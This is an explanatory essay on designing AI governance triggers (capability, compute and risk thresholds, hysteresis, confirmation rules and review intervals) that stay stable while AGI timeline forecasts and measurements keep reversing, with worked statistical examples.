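# Designing AI governance triggers that stay stable when risk forecasts keep reversing

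## What a governance trigger is and how it becomes unstable

An AI governance trigger is a rule, set in advance, that requires a specific action when an indicator reaches a specific level. The indicator may be a model's score on a test of dangerous skills or the amount of computation used to train it. The action may be stronger safeguards, a government review, a licence requirement or a pause in development. Companies have published such triggers since 2023, and legislators have begun to write them into law. All of them depend on someone being able to tell which side of the threshold a model is on, which is hardest for models close to it.

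In a hypothetical case, a developer has promised stronger safeguards for any model that correctly answers at least 70 percent of a 200-question test on making biological weapons. Its newest model scores 71 percent in March, 69 percent in June and 71 percent in September. The June score differs from the other two by only four questions. In March the developer must add the safeguards. In June the rule no longer requires them, and they cost money and annoy legitimate biologists, so the developer has to decide whether to remove them. If it does, it has to decide in September whether to restore them, run the test again to be sure, or raise the threshold to 75 percent on the grounds that 70 was always too low.

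More testing does not make a verdict stable when the true value sits exactly at the threshold. Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Finite-Sample Decision Instability in Threshold-Based Process Capability Approval*, proved a result about factories that also applies here. Manufacturers accept or reject a production process by estimating an index of its precision from a sample of parts and comparing the estimate with a fixed pass mark, often 1.33. The chance of passing is approximately Φ(√n (C − C₀)/σ), where C is the true value of the index, C₀ the pass mark, n the sample size, σ a measure of the noise and Φ the normal distribution function. When C equals C₀, the formula gives one half, however large the sample. A larger sample does narrow the range of true values for which the verdict is doubtful, in proportion to 1/√n. In the invented case, a model whose true rate of correct answers was 72 percent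 would still fall short of 70 on about one 200-question test in four, and on about one 800-question test in ten. These figures include only the error from sampling questions, not the other sources of error in testing an AI model.

### Capability thresholds, licensing triggers and scaling commitments

A capability threshold is the level of dangerous ability at which a developer's policy or a law calls for stronger safeguards on a model. OpenAI, for example, sets one where a model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats. The wording appears in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve developers' policies by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

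A licensing trigger is a legal condition under which a developer needs permission or government review before training or releasing a model. A statute might forbid any training run above 10²⁷ floating-point operations (FLOP, the individual calculations in a run) without a permit. The European Union's existing threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP requires testing and reporting but no permit. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes the stronger form, in which a company that crosses the threshold must notify a regulator, who may hold a veto or may have to approve the next step.

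A scaling commitment is a developer's promise not to train or release stronger models unless stated safeguards are in place. The Emirati company G42, for example, promises to pause further capabilities development if it cannot reach the level of security its policy requires. Scaling commitments usually use a capability threshold as their condition, so the same test result can trigger both, but the threshold calls for extra protection and the commitment calls for a halt.

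Thresholds should be set before anyone knows how a model will turn out, partly because safeguards take time to prepare. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) that protection against biological or advanced cyber risks may need long preparation, and that decisions become ad hoc without thresholds set in advance. Koessler and colleagues add that after a company finds a risk, it has strong incentives to argue that the risk is acceptable. *Avoiding the pitfalls of adaptive management implementation in Swedish silviculture* makes a similar case for foresters who adjust their methods as results come in, calling for agreement on target values and decision rules before monitoring detects a change.

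There is also a political argument for tying commitments to observed abilities. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) points out that people who expect a dangerous ability soon and people who expect it late or never can sign the same commitment, because the second group expects to do little more than run tests. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) made the same appeal to both camps. In the terms of *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026), such a commitment settles who acts and how without predicting when. This helps when forecasts keep reversing, because nobody has to rewrite the rule each time experts revise their dates. But the advantage lasts only as long as observations of the ability are more stable than the forecasts.

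Setting lines early also has drawbacks. The Carnegie Endowment concedes that today's commitments may look ill-conceived after another year or two of learning. Once a line is fixed, a company can no longer argue about what is acceptable, so it has more reason to produce a low risk estimate, as Koessler and colleagues note about limits on risk. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) says it is unclear whether developers' commitments would hold under pressure.

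### What the line measures

The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes four types of threshold by what they measure. They fail in different ways.

Compute thresholds are based on the amount of computation used to train a model. Anyone with access to the developer's records can calculate this amount, often before training begins, and a model that crosses the threshold can't later fall below it. But as algorithms improve, smaller training runs can produce the same abilities, so a fixed threshold misses dangerous small models and catches harmless large ones. For this reason, the Forum and Koessler and colleagues would use compute only as a first filter. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) instead makes compute the trigger for a pause, arguing that capability tests cannot find failure modes nobody has thought of. It would use such tests, with a substantial safety margin, to recalibrate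 the compute threshold. The choice between these approaches depends on whether one is more worried about trusting an incomplete test or stopping models that pose no danger.

Capability thresholds, the most common type in developers' policies, are more closely tied to harm, but they are subject to all the noise in capability tests. They also don't account for who will use the model or how. Even when a threshold is precise, people can still interpret it differently. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades these policies, criticizes one for defining a level in numbers without indicating how the company will measure it.

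Risk thresholds directly limit the likelihood and severity of harm. In US aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. AI lacks the accident records behind such figures. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) expresses the expected harm from each route of attack as N × P × h, where N is the number of attempts a year, P is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and h is the harm if it does. Because all three are uncertain and are multiplied together, a risk estimate can change by a larger factor than any one of them.

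An outcome threshold specifies an intolerable result and a set of scenarios that lead to it. A model crosses the threshold if it could "uniquely enable" one of those scenarios. Because of the word "uniquely", the result depends on what else is available, so a model could in principle drop back below the threshold when a rival releases an equally capable one, even though its own capabilities haven't changed. Developers that use different types of threshold can also reach different verdicts on the same model. Anterola and colleagues observe that Google DeepMind's cyber threshold depends on additional expected harm, while OpenAI's "High" threshold depends on what the model can do, so one model may cross OpenAI's threshold and remain below Google DeepMind's.

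### The settings of a trigger

The table lists the choices a designer makes besides the indicator, with values that the developer in the invented case might have picked.

| Setting | What it fixes | Invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | The quantity that someone measures | Share of correct answers on the test |
| Entry line | The reading that switches the safeguards on | 70 percent |
| Exit line | The reading that allows the developer to switch them off | Below 65 percent |
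| Buffer zone | The margin between the early-warning line and the level thought dangerous | 70 to 80 percent |
| Confirmation rule | How many readings must agree before the status changes | One to enter, two in a row to leave |
| Minimum stay | The shortest time a status lasts | Twelve months |
| Review cadence | How often someone re-examines the indicator or the rule | Test every three months, rule every year |
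| Amendment rule | Who may change the line, the indicator or the action | The board, with published reasons |

With these settings, the safeguards go on in March and stay on, mainly because of the gap between the entry and exit lines. Engineers call this hysteresis, meaning that the current status depends on the past status as well as the latest reading. *OperAItor* (2026), a design for running chemical plants, uses it to keep alarms from switching on and off repeatedly. A high alarm set at L comes on when the reading reaches L and clears only when it falls below L − h. With L at 70 and h at 5, a score of 69 changes nothing. A model whose true rate was exactly 70 would score below 65 by chance about one time in 20. It would do so twice in a row about one time in 400 if the errors in the two tests were independent, which they would not be if the tests used the same questions. The gap does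 not correct a mistaken entry. If the March score was high by chance, the developer keeps unnecessary safeguards for at least a year.

How much proof a threshold requires matters as much as where it is set. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), some developers applied heightened safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold. That standard makes safeguards easy to trigger but very hard to lift, since Carnegie Endowment expects testers will probably never be able to fully rule out a dangerous capability.

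A buffer zone gives people time to respond. The chemical plant's alarm sounds before the protective limit is reached, so a worsening fault sets off a warning, then an automatic interlock, and finally a shutdown. For AI, a buffer also helps because most tests set tasks easier than the real one. A model that passes may be close to having the dangerous ability, and the Carnegie Endowment suggests that commitments take effect at that point.

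Confirmation rules make triggers steadier but slower. *Fire Now, Fire Later* (2019), on software that predicts failures in business processes, describes an alarm that sounds only after the predicted probability has stayed above a threshold for κ consecutive events, where κ = 1 is the ordinary alarm. *Classification of Methods to Reduce Clinical Alarm Signals for Remote Patient Monitoring* (2023) reports that waiting 14 seconds before sounding an intensive-care alarm halved the number of false alarms, and waiting 19 seconds cut it by 67 percent. Those monitors read the patient continuously, whereas a developer that tests every three months would have to wait another three months for a second reading, unless it repeated the test immediately.

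The time between reviews can vary. *Considering Fish as Recipients of Ecosystem Services* describes river and lake monitoring programmes that sample less often after a long period without readings above the threshold, then more often again when an indicator changes.

Sources give conflicting advice on amendment. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) says that any legal definition of frontier AI must be open to change, because a metric that works now may not work in a year. METR warns against changes made "in a rushed or opaque way". All twelve policies that METR compared in December 2025 provided for their own revision, and nine contained capability thresholds.

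### False alarms and missed alarms

A trigger can err by firing when the danger is absent or by failing to fire in time when it is present. *Sense Less, Miss Less* (2026), a study of radio systems that watch for movement, counts an alarm as a success only if it arrives after the event begins and before a deadline D or the end of the event, whichever comes first, so a late alarm counts as a miss. The designer then minimises the share of missed events while keeping false alarms per minute and measurements per second within set limits. Designers of AI triggers face the same three-way trade between misses, false alarms and the cost of testing. A confirmation rule reduces false alarms partly by delaying the trigger, which makes some true alarms too late.

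In AI, a missed alarm usually does more harm than a false one. A false alarm means delay, expense and refused requests from honest users, most of which the developer can reverse. A missed alarm may mean that a dangerous model's weights, the numbers that make it up, have been stolen or published, and nobody can recall them. If a false alarm does harm F and a missed one does harm M, acting is worthwhile once the probability of danger exceeds F/(F + M). If a missed alarm is nineteen times as harmful, that threshold is 5 percent. On this reasoning, the developer should impose safeguards on weak evidence and require stronger evidence before lifting them.

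The ratio varies by action, though. *Choosing optimal trigger points for ex situ, in toto conservation* considers whether to take an entire wild population into captivity. Waiting risks further decline, but it also lets managers learn how fast the population is declining and whether protection in the wild might work, while capture gives up much of their future flexibility. A pause in AI development resembles capture more than a content filter does, because a developer that stops while its competitors continue may not regain its position. Frequent false alarms also cause problems. METR was already worried in 2023 about evaluations that "constantly sound false alarms", and *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that different parties will tolerate the two errors to different degrees.

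### Status flips, rule amendments and changed assessments

Instability takes two forms. A status flip is a change of status under an unchanged rule, as when safeguards go on in March, off in June and on again in September. A rule amendment changes the line, the indicator or the required action. Suppose the developer raises the entry line to 75 in June. The September score of 71 then triggers nothing, and the safeguards stay off unless scores rise. Counting only flips would make this policy look steadier. The two forms may also affect each other, since a developer held in a burdensome status for a long time has more reason to rewrite the rule. Some amendments are clearly needed, as when every new model passes a test and the test no longer distinguishes among them.

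What the developer should do in June depends on why the assessment changed. The model itself may have changed. Further training can add or remove an ability, and access to new tools can make the same weights more dangerous. If the developer has retrained the model to forget the relevant biology, and the loss of ability is real and lasting, the rule is meant to allow an exit.

The measurement may also have changed while the model stayed the same. Carnegie Endowment notes that a model that seems safe may show the ability under different prompting or fine-tuning, and one that seems dangerous may have memorised similar tasks. If a score drops from 71 in March to 69 in June after the testers replaced leaked questions, the March score may have been too high. Running the March version of the model on the June test would mostly show whether the model or the test caused the drop.

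The remaining possibility is that people changed their minds about what is dangerous. OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* summarises a meeting convened by the UK AI Security Institute and the OECD, where participants acknowledged that thresholds carry value judgements and called for regular reassessment of the main ones. Judgements of danger also depend on facts outside the model, such as how many people would misuse it and how well society could respond. The baseline can change too. Anterola and colleagues base their cyber calculations on an estimate of about $500 billion a year in global cybercrime damage, with a 90 percent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to $16.6 billion, so a regulator that switched from one figure to the other would change its baseline by a factor of thirty without testing any model. A new judgement of this kind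 is a reason to amend the rule openly, because recording it as a new reading under the old rule would make it look as though the model had changed.

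## Forecasts and surveys: how often assessments of AI risk reverse

Since 2020, forecasts of advanced AI have moved mostly towards earlier dates. The one clear exception came in 2025, when many prominent forecasters moved their dates later. In 2026 they moved them earlier again, some to before their original dates. A trigger based on observed abilities doesn't use these dates directly, but boards and legislators partly rely on them to decide how urgent a rule is and how much time a buffer should allow. Forecasters also take much of their evidence from the tests that triggers depend on.

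### Three dated series

The longest public series comes from Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions. Barnett (2020), in *When will the first general AI system be devised*, asked them for the date of the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do most of what people can. About 1,900 have now answered. According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, the median answer in 2020 was 50 years away. By December 2024 it was 2031. It then moved later. In about October 2025 it was October 2033, and in February 2026 it was still 2033. Longterm Wiki's copy of the page shows September 2032 in mid-March, and by the second half of November 2026 Metaculus gave 15 April 2030. These are snapshots, so smaller swings between them don't appear.

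Even this one temporary shift in the forecast could have switched a badly designed trigger off and on again. A rule requiring extra safeguards whenever the Metaculus median was less than seven and a half years away would have had them on in December 2024, off in October 2025 and on again by March 2026. If the rule had lifted the safeguards only once the median reached nine years away, they would have stayed on throughout.

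AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives the second series, the median AGI dates of Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland. Both helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research within a few years.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | – |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | – |
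| November 2020 | 2030 | – |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| July 2022 | – | 2050 |
| December 2022 | 2027 | – |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Mid-2024 | – | 2035 |
| December 2024 | – | 2032 |
| February 2025 | 2028 | – |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July 2025 | – | 2033 |
| August 2025 | End of 2029 | – |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

The oldest entries are rough. Kokotajlo's 2070 date was reconstructed from a forecast of a 30 percent chance by 2040, and his November 2020 figure was for a "point of no return", which may not coincide with AGI.

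Both men then moved their forecasts earlier again. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. An automated coder is an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) shortened their dates slightly. The largest revision came on 10 November, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as before. Kokotajlo had previously given even odds that a superhuman AI researcher, one good enough to replace a company's human researchers, would arrive before 2029. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected it in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed development. They put the chance that an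 AI would beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028 at between 35 and 65 percent.

So each man has reversed direction twice, once in 2025 and once in 2026. Several newspapers made the first reversal look larger than it was by comparing 2027, the year the authors had considered the single most likely, with later medians or with the output of a new model. The authors' medians in April 2025 were 2028 and 2031. The 2026 revisions are also hard to compare with the earlier ones, because they concern different milestones and because in August the authors decided that their dates assume development at the fastest technically feasible pace. Changing a definition is close to amending a rule, and the resulting shift in the date is little evidence of whether AI is progressing faster.

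The third source is a standing panel of experts that the Forecasting Research Institute surveys in successive waves. The institute's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) compares the first wave with the eighth, counting only people who answered both. On a scale of technological impact, the share of experts who chose "technology of the century" as the most likely outcome for AI rose from 38 to 53 percent. Among superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, the most common choice moved from "technology of the decade" to "technology of the century". The panel's median expert also expected AGI by 2050, twenty years later than the Metaculus date, on a definition that requires most panellists to agree that AGI has arrived. Because the comparison covers only two waves, it cannot show whether forecasts reversed between them, so it neither confirms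 nor contradicts the 2025 reversal.

Other forecasters' timelines reversed in the same way. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) reports that Ryan Greenblatt cut his probability of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25 percent to about 15 percent. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* plots the medians of fifteen forecasters, including Metaculus and FutureSearch itself. Most of these medians moved earlier between 2023 and 2025. During 2025, several forecasters moved their medians later and only Benjamin Todd moved his earlier. Everyone who revised between January and April 2026 moved earlier.

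Fifteen forecasters moving together provide much less evidence than fifteen independent ones. Kokotajlo attributed his February 2025 revision mainly to an argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, and his August figure followed a conversation with Greenblatt. Lifland's move from 2031 to 2033 in July 2025 was partly a response to "downlift", presumably METR's finding that month that AI tools slowed programmers down. Sixteen months later, the same people moved sharply in the opposite direction in response to a different METR estimate. A confirmation rule that required two of these forecasters to agree would often count the same evidence twice.

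Some movement towards later dates is also expected. If AGI is equally likely to arrive in any month, each month without it pushes the median date back by a month, even though nobody has learned anything about the speed of progress. The 2025 revisions were larger than that. Kokotajlo's median moved by well over two years in eleven months.

### Disputes over measurement

People's estimates of how AI affects their work can differ widely from the measured effect. In METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), 16 programmers worked on 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards believed it had done so by 20 percent. The tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, with a 95 percent interval from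 2 to 39 percent longer.

METR began a follow-up later in 2025 with some of the same developers and a larger group of new ones, and reported the results in February 2026. Returning developers took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI, and new recruits 4 percent less, though both confidence intervals included zero. The estimates had changed from a slowdown to a speedup, but the tools and participants had also changed, and METR thought the new figures understated the speedup. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* explains that people who expected AI to help them were less willing to join a study that might forbid it. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) adds that many developers now run several AI agents at once, so the time spent on each task is no longer a good measure of output. METR is redesigning the experiment and has explored other methods, including automated analysis of the agents'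 transcripts.

Whether a trigger based on how much AI speeds up research would fire depends on the choice of measurement. METR's follow-up implies that developers worked between 1.04 and 1.2 times as fast with AI. An internal survey at Anthropic in April 2026 gave an average of 4 times for coding. Kokotajlo weighed these and other estimates and settled on 2. A threshold of 1.5 would be crossed under the last two estimates but not under METR's. Hysteresis could not fix that, because the gap comes from the choice of indicator.

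The biology trials are relevant to thresholds such as OpenAI's, which depends on whether a model helps novices to create known threats. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI and the internet or the internet alone for laboratory work related to building a virus. About 5 percent of the AI group and 7 percent of the other group completed the core sequence, a difference that chance could easily explain. Pooling the individual tasks gave an estimated 1.4-fold improvement with AI, but the interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on written and computer-based problems instead, and found that those with AI were about four times as accurate as those without. These results can both be true because the tasks differed, and a policy that refers only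 to "assistance" does not specify which kind of task counts.

In METR's capability update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that the abilities relevant to automating AI research are rising fast and getting harder to measure. METR's main measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Models did worse where the work required judgement. METR's staff judged none of the new AI evaluations that the models designed useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

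In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, forecast that the longest time horizon on software tasks would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. In March METR estimated that a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had already reached about 12 hours, up from about five for the previous best model. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative, though the interval on the new estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The model had succeeded at nearly all of METR's tasks, so the test could no longer show much about how far the model's abilities extended beyond them. A threshold anywhere between 6 and 60 hours would have fallen within that interval.

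Estimates of how fast AI time horizons are growing look more reliable than estimates of the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with more realistic uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were systematically off. An error of that size would shift the date at which a model crosses a fixed threshold by about eight months if horizons double every seven months, roughly the pace from 2019 through 2025, and by about five months at the faster recent pace of one doubling every four months. The scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that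 take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30. A tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

A larger dispute is over how well such tests reflect real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google published on their own research tasks. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolations were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. With the four-month doubling time, a factor of 33 is about 20 months of progress. Forecasts of near-term benchmark scores have a better record. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey in which the median forecast was mostly right on benchmarks related to AI research. The reversals seem to come more from how people interpret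 the scores than from errors in predicting them.

### Justified revision and noise

Reversals alone don't show that anything has gone wrong, since a forecaster who never changes course is ignoring evidence. William Nordhaus gave the standard test in *Forecasting Efficiency* (1987). If a forecast uses all the available information, its earlier revisions can't be used to predict the next one. A forecaster whose revisions tend to continue in the same direction is reacting too slowly, while one whose revisions tend to reverse is overreacting and then correcting. Nordhaus found slow reaction in many published forecasts. FutureSearch applies the same idea informally, treating a hunch about the direction of its next update as a reason to update now.

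Lifland looks slow to update by this test. His first five revisions in the table, from 2060 down to 2031, all went in the same direction. If each had been equally likely to go either way, all five would match about one time in sixteen. This is suggestive, but the evidence is only five revisions by one person.

For forecasts stated as probabilities there is a sharper test. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (2021), Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin define movement as the sum of the squared changes in a probability. They measure uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is largest at 50 percent and zero at 0 or 100. For a calibrated forecaster the two are linked:

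E[Σ(pₜ₊₁ − pₜ)²] = E[p₀(1 − p₀) − p_T(1 − p_T)]

Here p₀ is the first forecast and p_T the last. If today's probability is p and tomorrow's probability, q, will on average equal p, then the expected squared change is E[q²] − p². This equals the expected fall in uncertainty, p(1 − p) − E[q(1 − q)], and adding up the days gives the formula. On average, a forecaster's squared changes should therefore add up to the fall in uncertainty. More movement than that indicates noise or overreaction, and less indicates slow updating.

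Suppose a panel's probability that a model is dangerous goes 30, 60, 30, 60, 30 percent. Each of the four changes is 0.3, which squares to 0.09, so the total movement is 0.36. Uncertainty is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 at both the start and the end, so the panel is no more certain than when it began.

The forecast may still have been right every time. A first test might have shown a dangerous skill, an audit might have found that the questions had leaked, and a new test and a second audit might have had the same results. The formula holds on average over many forecasts, so a single forecast can swing more by chance. But calibration limits how often this can happen. A calibrated forecaster at 30 percent can later reach 60 at most half the time, because events given 60 percent must happen 60 percent of the time, and reaching 60 more often would put the overall probability above 30 percent. By the same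 reasoning, a forecaster at 60 can fall back to 30 at most four times in seven. The full path, from 30 to 60 and back twice, therefore has a probability of at most ½ × 4/7 × ½ × 4/7, or about 8 percent. Thirty such paths in a hundred forecasts would show that the forecasters were overreacting, but one proves nothing, especially if somebody picked it out because it swung so much.

This test can't yet be applied well to AI forecasts. Most of the series above give median dates, to which the formula doesn't apply, and none of the questions has resolved. Greenblatt's probabilities are in the right form, but one revision is far too few to judge. To find out whether its own risk assessments are noisy, an organisation would need to record probabilities for many short-term questions, such as whether the next model will pass a given test by a given date, and keep every revision.

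Until then people have to judge revisions by their reasons, and they disagree about the largest recent one. Before METR's estimate, even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's model gave less than a 4 percent chance to an acceleration as large as the one the project now infers, so by its own numbers a big revision was justified. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was surprised that others were surprised, since Anthropic had published an estimate of at least a 1.5-fold speedup six weeks earlier. If he is right, the revision was late, which is the fault Nordhaus described. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks it went too far. He largely endorsed METR's findings when they appeared but became less comfortable with them within weeks. He argues that the evidence concerns only the automation of AI research,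 not whether such AI would soon surpass experts in other fields, and that more computing power for experiments may explain much of the acceleration.

Tadepalli's first point matters for triggers because it separates two readings that forecasters often combine. A rule that applies once AI substantially speeds up AI research could reasonably have been triggered in November 2026, but METR's estimate doesn't contain the evidence needed to trigger a rule that requires superhuman ability across all fields.

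### Lessons from weather forecasting

Meteorologists have studied the same problem with far more data, since they forecast each day's weather many times. *Flip-Flop Index* (2019), by Deryn Griffiths and colleagues at Australia's Bureau of Meteorology, proposed a measure of backtracking. The measure adds up the sizes of all the revisions, subtracts the range between the highest and lowest forecasts, and divides by the number of forecasts minus two. A forecast that moves in only one direction scores zero, however far it goes. The path 30, 60, 30, 60, 30 has revisions totalling 120 points and a range of 30, so it scores 90/3 = 30 points.

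The revisions to Lifland's nine medians total 33 years, and the medians span 29 years. The four-year difference, divided by seven, gives an index of about 0.6 years, which is very low for a forecast that moved by almost three decades. By this measure, his record is mostly a trend with one turn. The index doesn't show whether the turn was justified. Unlike the test of movement, it requires neither probabilities nor outcomes, so a developer could calculate it for its own assessments from the first few revisions.

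Hurricane forecasters try to avoid backtracking. The US National Hurricane Center issues a new track forecast every six hours. When its computer models shift, its forecasters normally move the official track toward the new results in small steps, because reversing a large change six hours later would damage their credibility. They call back-and-forth swings in the track the windshield-wiper effect.

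Forecasters are often right to move only part of the way toward a new model run, because one run is noisy and averaging it with earlier runs should give a forecast somewhere in between. Partial movement becomes a distortion when forecasters publish a smaller change than they believe in. Readers then get a number that doesn't match the forecasters' own estimate, and the next revision becomes predictable. The movement test would detect this over many forecasts. For example, a probability that climbs from 30 to 100 percent in seven equal steps has a movement of only 0.07, against a fall in uncertainty of 0.21.

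A governance rule can smooth the response instead of the forecast. Suppose the risk indicated by the evidence on a model jumps from 30 to 60 percent and stays there, assessors report at the jump and every three months afterward, and safeguards apply above 55 percent. An assessor who closes half the remaining gap each time reports 45, then 52.5, then 56.25, so the safeguards start six months after the jump. If the assessor reports 60 at once and the rule requires two readings in a row above 55, they start after three months. If both the assessor and the rule smooth, they start after nine. If the jump is a false alarm that disappears by the next reading, the safeguards stay off in all three cases, but only the unsmoothed report shows that the evidence briefly indicated a risk above the threshold.

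Smoothing a forecast makes the most sense when the people who use it have no rule of their own. Coastal residents deciding whether to leave home, for example, may stop heeding a forecast that keeps changing. Frontier developers and regulators are few, and they can write a delay into the trigger that suits each action. Extra monitoring can follow a single high reading, while a pause should probably wait for more. If assessors have already smoothed the number, developers and regulators can't choose how long to wait before each action. For AI triggers, assessors should therefore report what they believe and how uncertain they are, and the trigger rule should provide the stability.

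### What experts want from thresholds

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, asked experts how such rules should work. The survey ran in September and October 2024. The researchers invited 268 members of the OECD's network of AI experts and 111 other AI researchers, and 166 people took part. They rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Of those who gave their details, about a quarter worked in universities, a few worked in other fields, and the rest were spread fairly evenly across government, business and civil society.

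Respondents agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (an average of 1.56), that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set (1.54), and that a company should examine a system further before release if it exceeds a risk threshold (1.49). They also wanted thresholds to be future-proof (1.47) and enforceable (1.46). They firmly rejected leaving thresholds to AI companies alone (−1.43) and, less firmly, leaving them to governments alone (−0.42). They also opposed a single compute threshold (−0.53).

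Respondents disagreed about the actions that would matter most if risk assessments kept reversing. The statement that capability thresholds should decide whether development pauses was the second most divisive in the survey, and more than a fifth of respondents neither agreed nor disagreed with it. Respondents from business slightly opposed using compute thresholds to select systems for closer scrutiny (−0.17), while the others favoured it (0.79). Business respondents were also less inclined to think that weak model evaluations make capability thresholds hard to set (0.67 against 1.46), although their sector includes the companies that run many of those evaluations.

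The survey captures opinion in late 2024, before the forecasts had turned in either direction. The researchers did not ask whether thresholds are a good idea, and they acknowledge that their questions may have implied that thresholds are. Every question was optional, and the number of answers fell from about 160 at the start to about 113 at the end. Respondents' wish for thresholds that are both future-proof and sensitive to uncertainty gives a designer little help, since a rule can satisfy the first by staying fixed and the second by changing. The questions covered who should set thresholds, when to check them and what to do when a system exceeds one, but not what should happen when a later reading falls back below the threshold.

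## Mathematical models: separate entry and exit lines, buffers and review intervals

The simplest trigger with two lines comes from electronics. A circuit that compares a wavering voltage with one fixed threshold switches back and forth whenever noise carries the voltage across it. In 1934 Otto Schmitt, an American graduate student, invented a circuit that avoids this. The Schmitt trigger feeds part of its output back to its input, so once it is on, the input has to fall to a lower voltage to switch it off. In one common version, whose output is either +10 or −10 volts, the input has to rise above +1 volt to switch the output on and fall below −1 volt to switch it off. Between those voltages, the output stays as it was. Engineers use the circuit to clean up the signal from a mechanical switch, whose contacts bounce for a moment when they close.

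A policy's entry and exit lines work in the same way, and someone has to decide how far apart to put them.

### Flips and delays in a worked example

Suppose a model's true risk stays at 50 on a scale from 0 to 100 for five years, and a developer measures it every quarter, for a total of 20 readings. Each reading has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 5. With a single line at 50 for both entry and exit, each reading is equally likely to fall above or below the line, so the status has an even chance of changing at each of the 19 steps between readings. On average, the status will flip 9.5 times even though the model's true risk never changes.

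With the entry line at 55 and the exit line at 45, a reading has a 15.9 percent chance of landing above 55 and the same chance of landing below 45. The trigger turns on only when a reading is above 55 and turns off only when one is below 45, so the expected number of flips falls to about 3. The average wait for a flip is 1/0.159, or 6.3 reviews.

A confirmation rule, which requires two crossings in a row, lengthens the wait much further. If each reading has a probability p of crossing the line, the first crossing takes 1/p reviews on average. The next reading confirms it with probability p; otherwise the count starts again. The average wait for two in a row is therefore 1/p + 1/p², which here is 46 reviews, or 11.5 years. Over the five years, the developer would expect about 0.4 flips.

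This steadiness delays detection when the danger is real. Suppose the true risk jumps to 60 while the safeguards are off. Each reading then has an 84.1 percent chance of exceeding 55, so a rule that requires one reading above 55 detects the jump after 1.2 reviews on average, and a rule that requires two in a row detects it after 2.6. The second rule therefore leaves a more dangerous model running without the safeguards for about four more months. The delay is longer for smaller rises. If the risk rises only to 53, the average wait is 2.9 reviews with one reading and 11.3 with two.

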